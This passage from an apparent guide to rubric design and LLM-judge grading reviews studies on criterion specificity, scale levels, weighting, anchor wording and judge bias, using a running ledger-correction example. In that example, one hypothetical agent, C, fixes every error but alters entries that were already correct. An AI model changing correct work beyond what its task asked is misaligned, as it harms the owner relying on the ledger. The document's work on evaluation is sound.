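The checklist shows which errors each agent fixed, and two graders would rarely disagree about whether an entry is now right. But C gets full marks, because no item covers the entries that were already right. The checklist's author can add one, such as "every entry that was correct is unchanged". C would then lose one point out of 15, but so would an agent that ruined thirty entries. A grader who notices some other kind of damage has nowhere to record it. The grader decides only what counts as "met", which is easy for an amount in a ledger and harder for "the memo is clear".

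C's level on the graded ledger criterion reflects the damage, even if the criterion's author never imagined that an agent might alter correct entries, because the criterion covers the state of the finished ledger. Graded levels alone don't ensure this, since C would get level 4 under the earlier criterion, "errors corrected". A level also doesn't show what went wrong, as an agent that overlooked three errors and damaged nothing would get level 2 as well. The grader has to decide which level fits when the work falls between two descriptions, and the author has to decide how much each level is worth. With equal weights, all three outputs tie, since each level gained on the ledger is a level lost on the memo.

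A grader who gives one mark out of ten can consider everything, including how the parts interact. For example, B's memo does more harm because it is well written and would persuade the owner to trust a bad ledger, which neither rubric above accounts for. But the grader must decide alone what matters and how much. One bookkeeper might give C a 9 for fixing every error, while another gives it a 3 for tampering with good entries. The agent's developer couldn't tell from either number what went wrong.

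### How specific the criteria should be

Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, tested whether more specific criteria help LLM judges tell good answers from bad ones. They used health questions from HealthBench and took answers written by physicians as the good ones. For the bad ones, they had a language model answer each question while following criteria that belonged to other, randomly chosen questions. Judges of several sizes from the Qwen family of models then scored both answers in four ways:

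- one overall score with no rubric
- 5 general criteria: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following
- 37 narrower criteria, each shared by many questions
- the criteria that physicians had written for that particular question

In the last three conditions, the judges scored each answer criterion by criterion, as in HealthBench. They preferred the good answer most often when they used the question-specific criteria. They also preferred it more often with the 37 shared criteria than with no rubric. Broad criteria often produced ties because the judges decided that both answers met them.

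This is some support for specific criteria, but the test favored them, because an answer written for another question's requirements will fail this one's. Separating two serious attempts at the same question would be harder, and people comparing agents usually need to do that. The first condition also has no criteria and uses a single number instead of a sum of verdicts, so it differs from the others in two ways at once.

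Specific criteria can also be badly written. Dhole and Agichtein had a model write rubrics, then used them to grade the physicians' answers with the same judge. The answers averaged 0.366 under the physicians' own criteria, 0.408 under rubrics the model wrote after seeing rubrics for similar questions, and −0.035 under rubrics it wrote without seeing examples. One reason may be that the model assigned negative points to desirable behavior. In a sample rubric, it attached −5 points to a criterion that begins "Avoids suggesting any home management", so a judge that correctly marks the criterion as met takes five points off a safe answer.

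*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems, has a useful rule that rubric items should state the right value. A judge can check "Calculates the length of side AB as 12 meters" without an answer key, whereas a wrong length would seem to satisfy "Calculates the length of side AB". The rubrics have a median of six criteria, which must not overlap and must together cover the whole answer. The judge may still give partial credit, from 0 to 1, on each criterion.

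Many qualities can't be reduced to a value like this. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges apply 931 yes/no criteria to reports from three research agents. The judges gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time (kappa 0.53). They disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on only 14–15% of those about listing things or going into depth. To answer a yes/no item about the quality of analysis, each judge still has to decide how good the analysis must be for a "yes". One agent's average score was 0.620 with one judge and 0.771 with the other.

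### How many levels

Autorubric, the software that Rao and Callison-Burch built, lets an author mix binary criteria (checklist items), ordinal criteria (graded levels) and nominal criteria, whose categories have no natural order, such as "too brief", "about right" and "too long". The author gives each category a value between 0 and 1. Rao and Callison-Burch tried all three kinds on 100 invented chatbot conversations with reference labels:

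| Kind of criterion | Exact agreement with the reference |
|---|---|
| Binary (factual accuracy) | 87.0% |
| Ordinal (satisfaction, helpfulness, naturalness, specificity) | 38–58%; within one level, 85–93% |
| Nominal (length of the reply) | 81.0% |

These results don't establish that binary criteria are the most reliable, because more levels give a judge more ways to be slightly wrong and each kind of criterion here covers different qualities. Naturalness had a higher kappa than factual accuracy (0.719 against 0.642), although the two figures use different versions of the statistic. Rao and Callison-Burch warn against ranking the kinds from one binary and one nominal criterion. The nominal result also obscures uneven errors, since the judge caught 70% of the replies that were too brief but only 14% of those that were too long.

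A fairer comparison keeps the criteria the same and changes only the number of levels. Sharma and colleagues did this with agents' research reports, using two levels ("met" and "not met") or three (adding "partly met"). Macro-F1 between LLM judges and people was about 0.72–0.76 with two levels and 0.53–0.57 with three. Part of the drop is expected because, if the categories were equally common, pure guessing would score about 0.50 with two levels and 0.33 with three. The actual drop is larger than that, so people and models do seem to differ often on what counts as "partly met".

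*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) argues for adding a middle level to yes/no grading. Cole treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cut-off. If every hidden score moves proportionally closer to the cut-off without crossing it, no verdict changes, so a system whose work barely passes gets the same verdicts as one whose work passes comfortably. A third grade adds a second cut-off, which some of the scores will cross. In tests on mathematics and science answers, all 14 artificial shifts of this kind were detectable with three grades but not with two. Cole therefore recommends scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, although the statistical model behind the argument did not fit HealthBench.

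These results conflict less than they seem to, because a middle level adds information only if graders can recognise it. The criterion "Corrects the March invoice to 412 dollars" has no sensible halfway point, while a memo can be clear about some changes and vague about others. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which documents a set of language models, describes the same problem on longer scales. The developers tried to write five descriptions for every criterion, but even experts struggled to score answers accurately on some criteria, so the developers made those binary.

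Other studies compare scales for an answer as a whole. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges score 15,406 chatbot answers in several formats, in order to pick the best answer to each prompt as training data. Here are three of the formats, with ranges across the judges:

| | Accept/reject | 1–5 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of levels | 1.7–2.0 | 3.3–4.2 | 7.0–9.9 |
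| Prompts with a tie for the top score | 77–78% | 60–66% | 40–47% |
| Selected answer is among the reference's best | 48–51% | 48–58% | 54–62% |

The effective number of levels is one divided by the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. If that chance is one in eight, the scale works like one with eight equally used levels. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 numbers on the longest scale, and mostly chose multiples of five, so it had about ten effective levels at most.

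The last row shows agreement with reference scores from GPT-4, not from people, and picking at random would score 36%. The first column is not evidence against checklists, because a single accept/reject verdict allows only two scores, while a checklist of 14 equally weighted items allows 15. When Gondara and colleagues trained small models on the selected answers, no format clearly beat the others.

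They also found that a common statistic can favour the wrong format. Kendall's tau-b, which measures agreement between two rankings and adjusts for ties, ranked accept/reject first for two of the three judges. If a judge accepts the best two of three answers, tau-b is about 0.82, but picking randomly between those two gets the best answer only half the time.

The most direct evidence on how well LLM judges agree with people comes from *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Twelve graduate students and six LLM judges scored the same 150 items on three scales. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the students' and the models' average scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one group scores consistently higher than the other.

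| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and each kind of material has only 25 items. On open-ended chat, which is probably closest to agents' work, 0–10 did best. The kind of material and the model both matter much more than the scale. On 0–5, individual judges ranged from 0.596 to 0.816. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so they tested the range of the numbers rather than how many levels graders had.

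*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) found a small advantage for finer scales. Ten models rated about 500 sentences for how toxic or how positive they were, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a 1–7 scale. The average error against human ratings was 0.44 points for the 0–1 and 0–100 scales, compared with 0.55 for 1–7 and −3 to 3. However, each human reference rating was an average over 10 or 15 people and usually a fraction, which a whole-number rating on a seven-point scale can't match exactly.

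On the −3 to 3 scale, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they read 0 as "neutral" when it was the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Changing the scale moved one judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Among the other scales, toxicity scores typically differed by only 0.07.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that five-point scales made LLM judges' scores for qualities such as coherence modestly more reliable, and that seven-point scales brought no consistent further gain. This suggests using a moderate number of levels, though more reliable scores are not necessarily closer to the scores people give.

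Even when two scales seem equivalent, their results may not be interchangeable. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the results to a 0–100 range. 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale. Rounding to whole numbers from 0 to 5 can shift a score by at most 10 points, so rounding alone can't explain these larger differences. Their share averaged 19.9% on tasks that call for judgement and 11.8% on those with checkable answers.

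Some of the scales were deliberately strange, such as 0.74 to 1.48. On that scale, 28.8% of scores for chat answers moved by more than 10 points in one analysis but 13.8% in another, so ordinary variation between runs probably explains part of the effect. Still, moving from 0–5 to 0–100 lowered the average score for chat answers from 97.4 to 93.3, which is enough to matter when comparing two systems graded on different scales.

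For a criterion that comes in degrees, about five described levels seems a sensible default. Judges given a finer scale use only a few more levels, and writing descriptions for 100 levels is impractical. This conclusion is tentative because most of the evidence comes from short texts, not the files that agents produce.

### How weights and scales decide a total

Once every criterion has a score, the total still depends on how many points each one can contribute. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a rubric for Korean argumentative essays whose 16 criteria add up to 100 points. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored six essays by school students and 24 by four language models. The models' essays averaged 71.79 points and the students' 53.44. Five of the criteria show where the difference came from:

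| Criterion | Printed scores | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage | 0, 5, 10 | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre | 0, 5 | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
| Depth of evidence | 1, 5 | 1.61 | 3.39 | +1.78 |
| Natural Korean phrasing | 0, 5 | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content | 0, 10 | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the 18.35-point gap. All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were the maximum, which an essay gets if errors make up less than 1% of its words. The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but their lead is uncertain because the three readers agreed poorly on those two criteria.

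The scores a criterion allows also affect how much it counts. Depth of evidence and register are both worth "5 points", but the lowest score is 1 for depth and 0 for register, so the best and worst essays differ by 4 points on depth and 5 on register. Nine of the 16 criteria start at 1, so an essay with the lowest score on every criterion would still get 9 out of 100. Creative content is all or nothing, so one reader's change of mind moves an essay's score by 10 points.

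Reasonable changes to the weights would not put the students ahead in this sample. If all 16 criteria counted equally, the gap would grow to about 21 points. The models' essays led on 12 criteria by a combined 23.39 points and trailed on four by 5.04, so those four would need more than 4.6 times their present weight to reverse the result.

The readers' scores in this study may also partly reflect their guesses about each essay's source, a problem that no reweighting can fix. They made these guesses while scoring, and they had helped to build the rubric after learning which of an earlier set of essays came from models.

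Duplicate items add weight to a criterion less visibly than assigned weights do. Dhole and Agichtein found that their generated rubrics often included one item that rewarded an answer for advising a transfer to hospital and another that penalised it for not doing so, so the same advice counted twice. Splitting one criterion into several smaller items has a similar effect unless the rubric's author divides the points among them.

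### When easy items outweigh an essential one

Suppose the person writing the ledger rubric considers accuracy essential and gives it more weight than any other item. The accuracy item is worth 3 points and requires the finished ledger to have at most one wrong entry. Eight items about the memo, such as having a title and naming the period covered, are worth 1 point each. A's terse memo meets four of them, and B's polished memo meets all eight.

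| Output | Memo items | Accuracy item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (one wrong entry) | 4 | 3 | 7/11 |
| B (eight wrong entries) | 8 | 0 | 8/11 |

B gets the higher score, although its ledger is useless. Accuracy is the heaviest item, but the memo items together are worth 8 of the 11 points. When points are summed, gains on some items can offset losses on others, so B's 4 extra memo points outweigh the 3 it loses on accuracy.

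If the accuracy item is worth W points, A gets 4 + W and B gets 8, so A scores higher only when W is greater than 4. An accurate ledger with a memo that fails every item gets only W points, so W must be greater than 8 to guarantee that it beats an inaccurate ledger with a perfect memo. A weight of 9 is enough, but accuracy then makes up 9 of the 17 points, and B still scores 47%. The guarantee also fails if someone adds two more memo items.

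C has three wrong entries, so it fails the yes/no accuracy item and gets no credit for correcting all 12 errors. If its memo meets six items, it scores 6 out of 11 and ranks below B, whose ledger is much worse. Replacing the yes/no item with graded levels would help C, but B could still make up lost accuracy points with its memo.

The same arithmetic applies to the ResearchRubrics benchmark, where weights have an absolute value of 4 or 5 for mandatory criteria and up to 3 for optional ones. In a plain weighted sum, meeting two optional criteria worth 3 points each more than makes up for missing a mandatory one worth 5. Calling a criterion mandatory therefore changes little unless the scoring rule requires work to meet it before any other points count.

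## How the wording of anchors changes scores

Only some of the things graders respond to should affect a score. Graders respond to an anchor's meaning, but they can also respond to its tone, the number beside it, and missing text at neighbouring levels.

### Four ways to rewrite an anchor

On the behavioural scale for the ledger task, the anchor for level 3 of "accuracy of the reported work" reads "The memo describes every change correctly but gives the wrong entry number for one." An author could alter it in four ways:

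| What changes | New version of level 3 | Should scores change? |
|---|---|---|
| What the anchor says | The memo describes every change correctly and gives the right entry number for each. | Yes. A memo with one wrong number no longer reaches level 3. |
| Its tone | The memo misidentifies one entry, although it describes no change wrongly. | No. The same memos qualify as before. |
| Which levels have text | Blank. Levels 2 and 4 keep their text. | Possibly. The grader has to work out what lies between them. |
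| Labels and order | The original sentence, but beside a 1 on a scale where 0 is best, or beside a B, or in a list that starts with the best level. | No, after converting the scores back. |

Only the first edit sets a new standard. Deleting the text leaves each grader to supply a standard, so two graders who used to agree may now reasonably differ. The edits to tone, labels and order should not change scores, so they are useful as tests. If scores do change, the grader is reacting to something other than the standard.

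Tone is hard to change without also changing the meaning. In "The memo carelessly misidentifies one entry", the word "carelessly" adds a claim about why the mistake happened, and a grader could decide that the claim doesn't fit.

### Examples that pull ratings towards them

An anchor can distort ratings even if it describes something that really happened. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, Murphy and Constans had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them. The scales contained examples of good or bad performance that occurred on the tapes but were not typical of the lecturer. Ratings moved in the direction of the examples.

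Half of the raters read the scale before watching the lecture and half read it afterwards. If the anchors worked by directing raters' attention during the lecture, they should have had more effect on those who read them first. There was no significant difference, so Murphy and Constans concluded that the anchors probably affected what raters recalled rather than what they noticed. This cautious conclusion rests on not finding a difference, and a larger study might find one.

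In the ledger task, the level 4 anchor includes naming an error that the agent could not resolve. If a memo does this but describes half of the changes wrongly, a grader who recognises the match may lean towards level 4. If this bias comes from memory, having the work open while grading should weaken it. Still, behavioural scales are usually built from notable acts, so rubric authors should check that each anchor is typical of work at its level.

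### Levels without text

Writing a description for every level takes effort and may add little. In the master's thesis *Will the Number of Behavioral Anchors Increase Rater Accuracy in Performance Evaluations?*, Byerly (2021) had 77 people rate six short clips of university lecturers on 13 five-point items. All five levels had examples for 41 of the raters, but only levels 1, 3 and 5 did for the other 36. Four graduate students experienced with such scales had agreed on reference scores.

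The two groups did not differ significantly in how far their ratings fell from the reference scores or how much they over- or under-rated. For two of the six lecturers, the groups differed in how consistently the items rose and fell together, but in opposite directions. An earlier thesis by Iseral, *Does Defining More Anchors on Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales Increase Rater Accuracy* (2020), found that raters over- and under-rated job interviews less with five examples than with three, but found no other gain in accuracy.

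Byerly's study could easily have missed a modest benefit, because about 204 people started it and most failed the attention checks or otherwise dropped out of the analysis. But the experts set their reference scores using the five-example form, which if anything should have favoured that form. For human raters, text at both ends and the middle of a five-point scale seems to provide most of the benefit of anchors.

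Good anchors for average work are scarce. Byerly cites Hauenstein and colleagues (2010), who point out that raters agree less about examples of average performance, so these examples often fail the agreement test that behavioural scales use.

A rubric author who leaves some scores undescribed should at least explain when to use them. In the Korean essay rubric that Park and Han studied, the criteria for sufficiency and depth of evidence describe only the lowest and highest scores. Across the whole rubric, 47 of the 1,440 scores readers gave (only 3%) lay between a criterion's minimum and maximum but matched no printed score, and the rubric doesn't define them. One sentence about when to use the levels in between would have removed the doubt.

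### The order and labels of the levels

Most rubrics number their levels and list them from worst to best. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLM judges depend on these conventions. Five models scored answers from four collections on a 1–5 scale that described every level. The researchers then listed the same descriptions from best to worst or in random order, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. They measured how well the scores correlated with reference scores from people or from GPT-4.1.

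These changes mostly moved GPT-4o's correlation by less than 0.03. They mattered more for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model. On one set of 320 answers, the Spearman correlation between its scores and the reference fell from 0.66 to 0.51 when the levels were in random order.

No arrangement was best for every judge. Roman numerals usually helped GPT-4o but generally made DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models less accurate. Listing the best level first raised GPT-4o's correlation with human scores slightly, from 0.57 to 0.59 on one collection and from 0.55 to 0.58 on another. Li and colleagues advise against using random order with any judge, but GPT-4o did better with it in 8 of 12 of their comparisons. Many of these differences are small enough to be noise, so keeping one arrangement throughout a comparison probably matters more than finding the best one.

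However, correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared the scores themselves in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* They kept the descriptions but reversed the numbers, so that "5 = Excellent" became "1 = Excellent". A judge that follows the descriptions should give an excellent answer a 1, and subtracting each new score from 6 should give the original score.

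Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so Kim and colleagues also ran the original rubric twice. The table shows four of their seven judges on a collection of news summaries:

| Judge | Same score on a second run | Same score with numbers reversed | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
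| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

Gemma-4-31B gives nearly identical scores when the grading is repeated, but its scores change more when the numbers are reversed. Without the first column, it would look almost as robust as GPT-5.4. Across five benchmarks, reversal caused more disagreement than repetition in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, although the difference was tiny in several.

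The effect also depended on the criterion. On the summaries, six of the seven judges were least affected when scoring consistency, which means checking a summary's claims against the article, and most affected when scoring coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge relies less on the numbers when it can check the work against something. This is plausible, though GPT-5.4 showed the opposite pattern. If it holds for agents' work, changing the labels should affect scores for "errors corrected" less than scores for "the memo is clear".

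Averaging the scores from both directions brought the judges' scores slightly closer to people's in 13 of 14 cases, but it took twice as many runs. Averaging any two runs removes some noise, so the reversal may explain only part of the improvement.

### Attaching a score to an example

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave the judge a reference answer and stated its score. They used GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o to produce the answers for scores from 1 to 4. One model wrote an answer to fit a level's description, and the other checked it.

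When the example had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that score. Changing the example's score could change Qwen3-8B's correlation with reference scores by nearly 0.2. With a full-mark example, the judges' scores were generally closest to human scores and were pulled much less toward the example's score. DeepSeek-V3 also gave lower scores than it had with no example, when it gave more than half of the answers a 5.

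Something similar happened to the people who rated lectures, but the judges had each answer in front of them and didn't need to remember it. An example may therefore distort scores even when graders don't rely on memory, so having the work open may protect them less than one would hope.

Including a single mediocre example in a judge's instructions is risky, but a full-mark example seems safer. Li and colleagues attached only one example at a time, so it is unclear whether the effects on scores would balance out if the instructions included an example for every level.

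### Positive and negative wording

Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, tested how a rubric's tone affects LLM grading. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade ten expert-graded essays from a US high-school history exam. The models used the official rubric, a positively worded version and a negatively worded version.

With the official wording, about 74% of the scores matched the experts' exactly. Positive wording raised the average by 0.2 points on the 0–6 scale, while negative wording lowered it by 1.2 points compared with the human scores. With negative wording, Gemini marked down middling essays about four times as often as GPT-4o did.

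A drop of 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale and would cause a lot of acceptable work to fail. But the study appeared in a student journal and used only ten essays, which is far too few to estimate the size of the effect.

The rewrites may also have changed more than the tone. Pol and Xie checked them with software that measures how similar two sentences are, and required a similarity of at least 0.95. But very similar sentences can still set different standards. "Gives the wrong number for one entry" and "gives the wrong number for some entries" are nearly identical, but the second covers much worse memos. Some of the drop may therefore come from the rubric becoming stricter.

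The result is enough to justify a check that takes little effort. A rubric author can write positive and negative versions of an anchor, confirm by hand that exactly the same work qualifies under both, and have the judge grade a sample with each.

### Adding detail and clarifying the text

When graders disagree, rubric writers often add text to the rubric. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) found that adding examples and context significantly improved agreement between people and LLM judges, but that the benefit depended on the subject and the model.

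Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, show how much the model can matter. They had three models mark 153 undergraduate psychology essays from three UK universities on a percentage scale, and varied three parts of the instructions:

- specificity: no criteria, a short summary of the grade boundaries, or the full rubric with descriptions of performance
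- calibration: nothing, the share of essays that usually get each grade, or that information plus a warning that LLMs bunch their scores near the average
- strategy: give a mark directly, judge several aspects first, or choose a grade band and weigh the evidence for and against it

Each model marked every essay under all 27 combinations. The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in a model's error came from each part:

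| Model | Parts with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Specificity (57%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Strategy (35%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Strategy (32%), calibration (24%) |

Only Gemini was clearly affected by how much of the rubric it was given. The percentages are rough, with a 95% interval of 29% to 78% for Gemini. Adding detail didn't reliably improve accuracy. At one university, the most accurate combination of model and instructions included no criteria, while at another, the most and least accurate combinations both used the full rubric.

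The typical error (root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses) differed by about four to five marks between the best and worst combinations at each university. The worst combinations were less accurate than giving every essay the average mark. But these gaps exaggerate the effect of the instructions, because Corsi and colleagues picked the extremes after seeing the results and the best and worst combinations at each university used different models. Their main advice, to test the instructions on local essays with the model that will do the marking, still seems right.

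Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tried a more targeted approach. They found the clauses of a rubric on which five LLM judges disagreed most, then had Claude Opus 5.5 read the disputed cases and the judges' reasons and rewrite those clauses. For comparison, Claude also rewrote the same number of other clauses, chosen at random. The procedure used no human scores.

On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from about 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting the random clauses had almost no effect, so the gain depended on which clauses the model rewrote. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. On two other collections, of medical conversations and casual chat, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance.

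With the clearer text, the judges interpreted the anchors in the same way as each other, but differently from the experts. This is a good reason to involve people in revising anchors, though the judge's low agreement with the reference scores in *Trace2Eval* shows that their involvement does not guarantee agreement.

People and models may read the wording of a top level differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one judge seldom used the top level "Entirely accurate", although human raters often chose it. On another rubric, all five judges gave the top level, "Fully clear and internally consistent throughout", to five answers whose human label was one level lower. So absolute wording doesn't simply make models stricter. The wording may not be the cause of these differences, since nobody tested whether rewriting the anchors would remove them.

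### Whether judges follow the text at all

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, question the assumption in these studies that a judge reads the criterion and compares the work with it. They trained classifiers to predict whether an LLM judge would mark a HealthBench criterion as met, using the text of the criterion but not the reply or the conversation.

The main classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88 on replies from four models. Balanced accuracy averages the classifier's accuracy on met and unmet criteria, so random guessing would score 0.50. Results were similar on ResearchRubrics, the benchmark of research reports.

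Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Someone who hasn't seen the ledger can still guess that "the memo fits on one page" will pass more often than "corrects all 12 errors". Many HealthBench criteria describe dangerous advice that most replies avoid, so "not met" is usually a safe guess for them. Criteria that the judge marked as not met were also longer on average, which may be because longer criteria ask for more.

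Bagaria and colleagues tried to get around this problem by reversing the meaning of criteria. For each of 1,000 conversations with replies from Gemma and Llama models, they had another model write a criterion with the opposite meaning. The reply stayed the same, so they expected the verdict to change every time.

| Outcome | Gemma's replies | Llama's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed | 16.8% | 32.2% |
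| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In almost all of the failures, the judge answered "not met" both times. It may be strongly biased toward "not met", but some of these verdicts could be correct. Suppose a criterion is "advises the user to see a doctor" and its opposite is "advises the user not to see a doctor". A reply that doesn't mention doctors fails both. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but that doesn't rule out such cases, because a reply can fail two criteria that are genuine opposites. The 16.8% and 32.2% figures therefore probably overstate how often the judge ignored the text.

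A second test kept each criterion fixed and varied the reply. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one reply meant to meet it and another meant to violate it. The judge passed only the reply meant to meet the criterion in 37.7% of pairs, and only the reply meant to violate it in 17.8%. It gave both replies the same verdict in the rest. Tossing a coin for each verdict would produce each of the first two results in about 25% of pairs, so the judge responded to the difference between the replies, but weakly.

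Difficulty can't explain this result, because both replies in a pair were judged against the same criterion. Faulty replies might explain some of it, since Mistral-7B, the small model that wrote them, may not always have followed its instructions. The researchers did, however, check the pairs by hand.

The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was also small and is far weaker than current judges. Bagaria and colleagues argue that the problem is not a lack of capacity, but they have little basis for that claim because they ran the reversal tests only on this judge. We can't assume that a frontier model fails as often.

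When Chen, Chen and colleagues tested judges on scientific claims, the judges usually kept their verdict even after a small edit had made it wrong. Anyone who relies on a judge can run a similar test by damaging a good piece of work in one specific way and checking whether the right criterion loses points. For the ledger, that could mean restoring one of the original errors or adding a false claim to an accurate memo.

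### RULERS: fixing the procedure in advance

If a judge interprets the rubric afresh each time, a change of wording can affect every score. In *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a model interprets the rubric once, before grading starts, and that interpretation then stays fixed.

First, a model turns the rubric into a checklist, with 20 items in the published tests. The software stores the checklist with a digital fingerprint, so that the judge uses identical instructions for every piece of work. The judge then gives each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and quotes passages from the work as evidence. A program checks that the quotes appear in the work.

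The program calculates a score for each criterion from the answers. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 6 and a criterion has four items, which get 2, 2, 1 and 1, or 6 of 8 possible points. The score is 1 + 5 × 0.75 = 4.75, which rounds to 5. If too few quotes pass the check, the program caps the score below a set level.

The last step is calibration. The software uses work that people have already scored to fit an adjustment that makes the distribution of the judge's scores match the human one. This can correct a judge that consistently scores too low, for example.

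Hong and colleagues tested the effect of wording with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They compared the original rubric with a paraphrase and a version that listed the levels in reverse order. On two collections of essays and one of summaries, the RULERS method agreed with human scores better than the other methods did under every version. Reversing the order barely affected RULERS, but asking the judge directly for a score worked much less well after the reversal, especially on school essays.

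The paraphrases were not perfectly equivalent, though. In the published example, "The explanation is crystal clear and completely logical" became "The writing demonstrates distinct clarity and flawless reasoning". The new wording covers the writing as a whole instead of just the explanation, and "flawless" may be a stricter standard than "completely logical". A method whose scores changed slightly may therefore have been following the new text correctly.

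The advantage of RULERS over direct scoring could also come from calibration, which has nothing to do with wording. Hong and colleagues checked this by giving direct scoring the same kind of calibration, with 200 human-scored examples for each method. The figures are quadratically weighted kappas:

| Material | Direct scoring, calibrated | RULERS |
|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.34 | 0.53 |
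| Short texts written from data | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.37 | 0.40 |

The checklist and quotes seem to help with essays, but on the other two kinds of material the gains are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. Calibration matters more than any other part of the system. In a separate comparison on school essays, removing calibration cut the kappa from 0.73 to 0.26, while interpreting the rubric afresh each time cut the kappa only to 0.70. Calibration requires human scores, so a team without them would keep the stable procedure but lose most of the agreement with people.

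A fixed checklist also preserves any mistakes in it. When Hong and colleagues converted their summary rubric three times, they got 20 items and the same three criteria each time, but the kind of evidence the items required varied a lot. The number of items that required a quoted sentence averaged 11.7, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two teams could start from the same rubric and end up with quite different procedures, so it makes sense to have people read the checklist and try it on work that has already been scored before fixing it.

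## Leniency and severity

A lenient grader scores everything too high, and a severe one scores everything too low. A judge can follow a fixed checklist consistently and still be severe, which is why calibration against human scores mattered more than any other step in the RULERS tests. Psychologists have measured leniency in several ways that don't always agree, and some popular measures of a grader's quality can't detect it.

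### Competing definitions

The term dates from 1929, when it described raters whose averages lay well above the midpoint of the scale. Half a century later, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, reviewed more than 20 articles from psychology journals and found four meanings:

- a tendency to give someone a higher rating than their behaviour warrants
- the habit of an "easy" rater, whose ratings are consistently higher than an external standard of true performance warrants
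- an average rating above the midpoint of the scale
- a "rating level effect", meaning a difference in the general level of the ratings

Severity is the reverse in each case. The first two definitions compare a score with what the work deserves, so applying them requires some idea of the work's true quality. The third needs only the scores, but it assumes that average performance belongs at the midpoint. Saal and colleagues point out that employers try to make this assumption false by choosing and training good people. The fourth avoids the assumption but doesn't show whether the scores are wrong. Anyone deciding whether an agent's work is acceptable needs one of the first two.

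Most of the articles measured leniency by comparing the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. A few tested whether some raters gave higher averages than others, or whether the ratings were skewed towards the top of the scale. The choice of measure can decide the result. Saal and colleagues describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form looked better on the average rating and on differences between raters, while the other looked better on skewness. The average can also hide large errors, since it may equal the midpoint when half of the raters are generous and half are harsh.

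### A good agent or a generous grader

A high average score can come from good work or from a lenient grader, and the average alone doesn't show which. As Saal and colleagues note, a group of weight lifters should get high ratings for strength, and those ratings don't make the rater lenient. Suppose that every ledger from one agent deserves level 3, and an accurate grader gives that agent an average of 3.0. Another agent's ledgers all deserve level 2, but a lenient grader adds a level to each, so this agent also averages 3.0.

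If both graders score both sets of ledgers, the accurate one gives averages of 3.0 and 2.0, and the generous one gives 4.0 and 3.0. The one-level difference between the graders is now clear, but the same four averages would appear if the second grader were accurate and the first were a level too severe. Comparing graders with each other shows only their relative severity, so determining which one is accurate requires reference scores.

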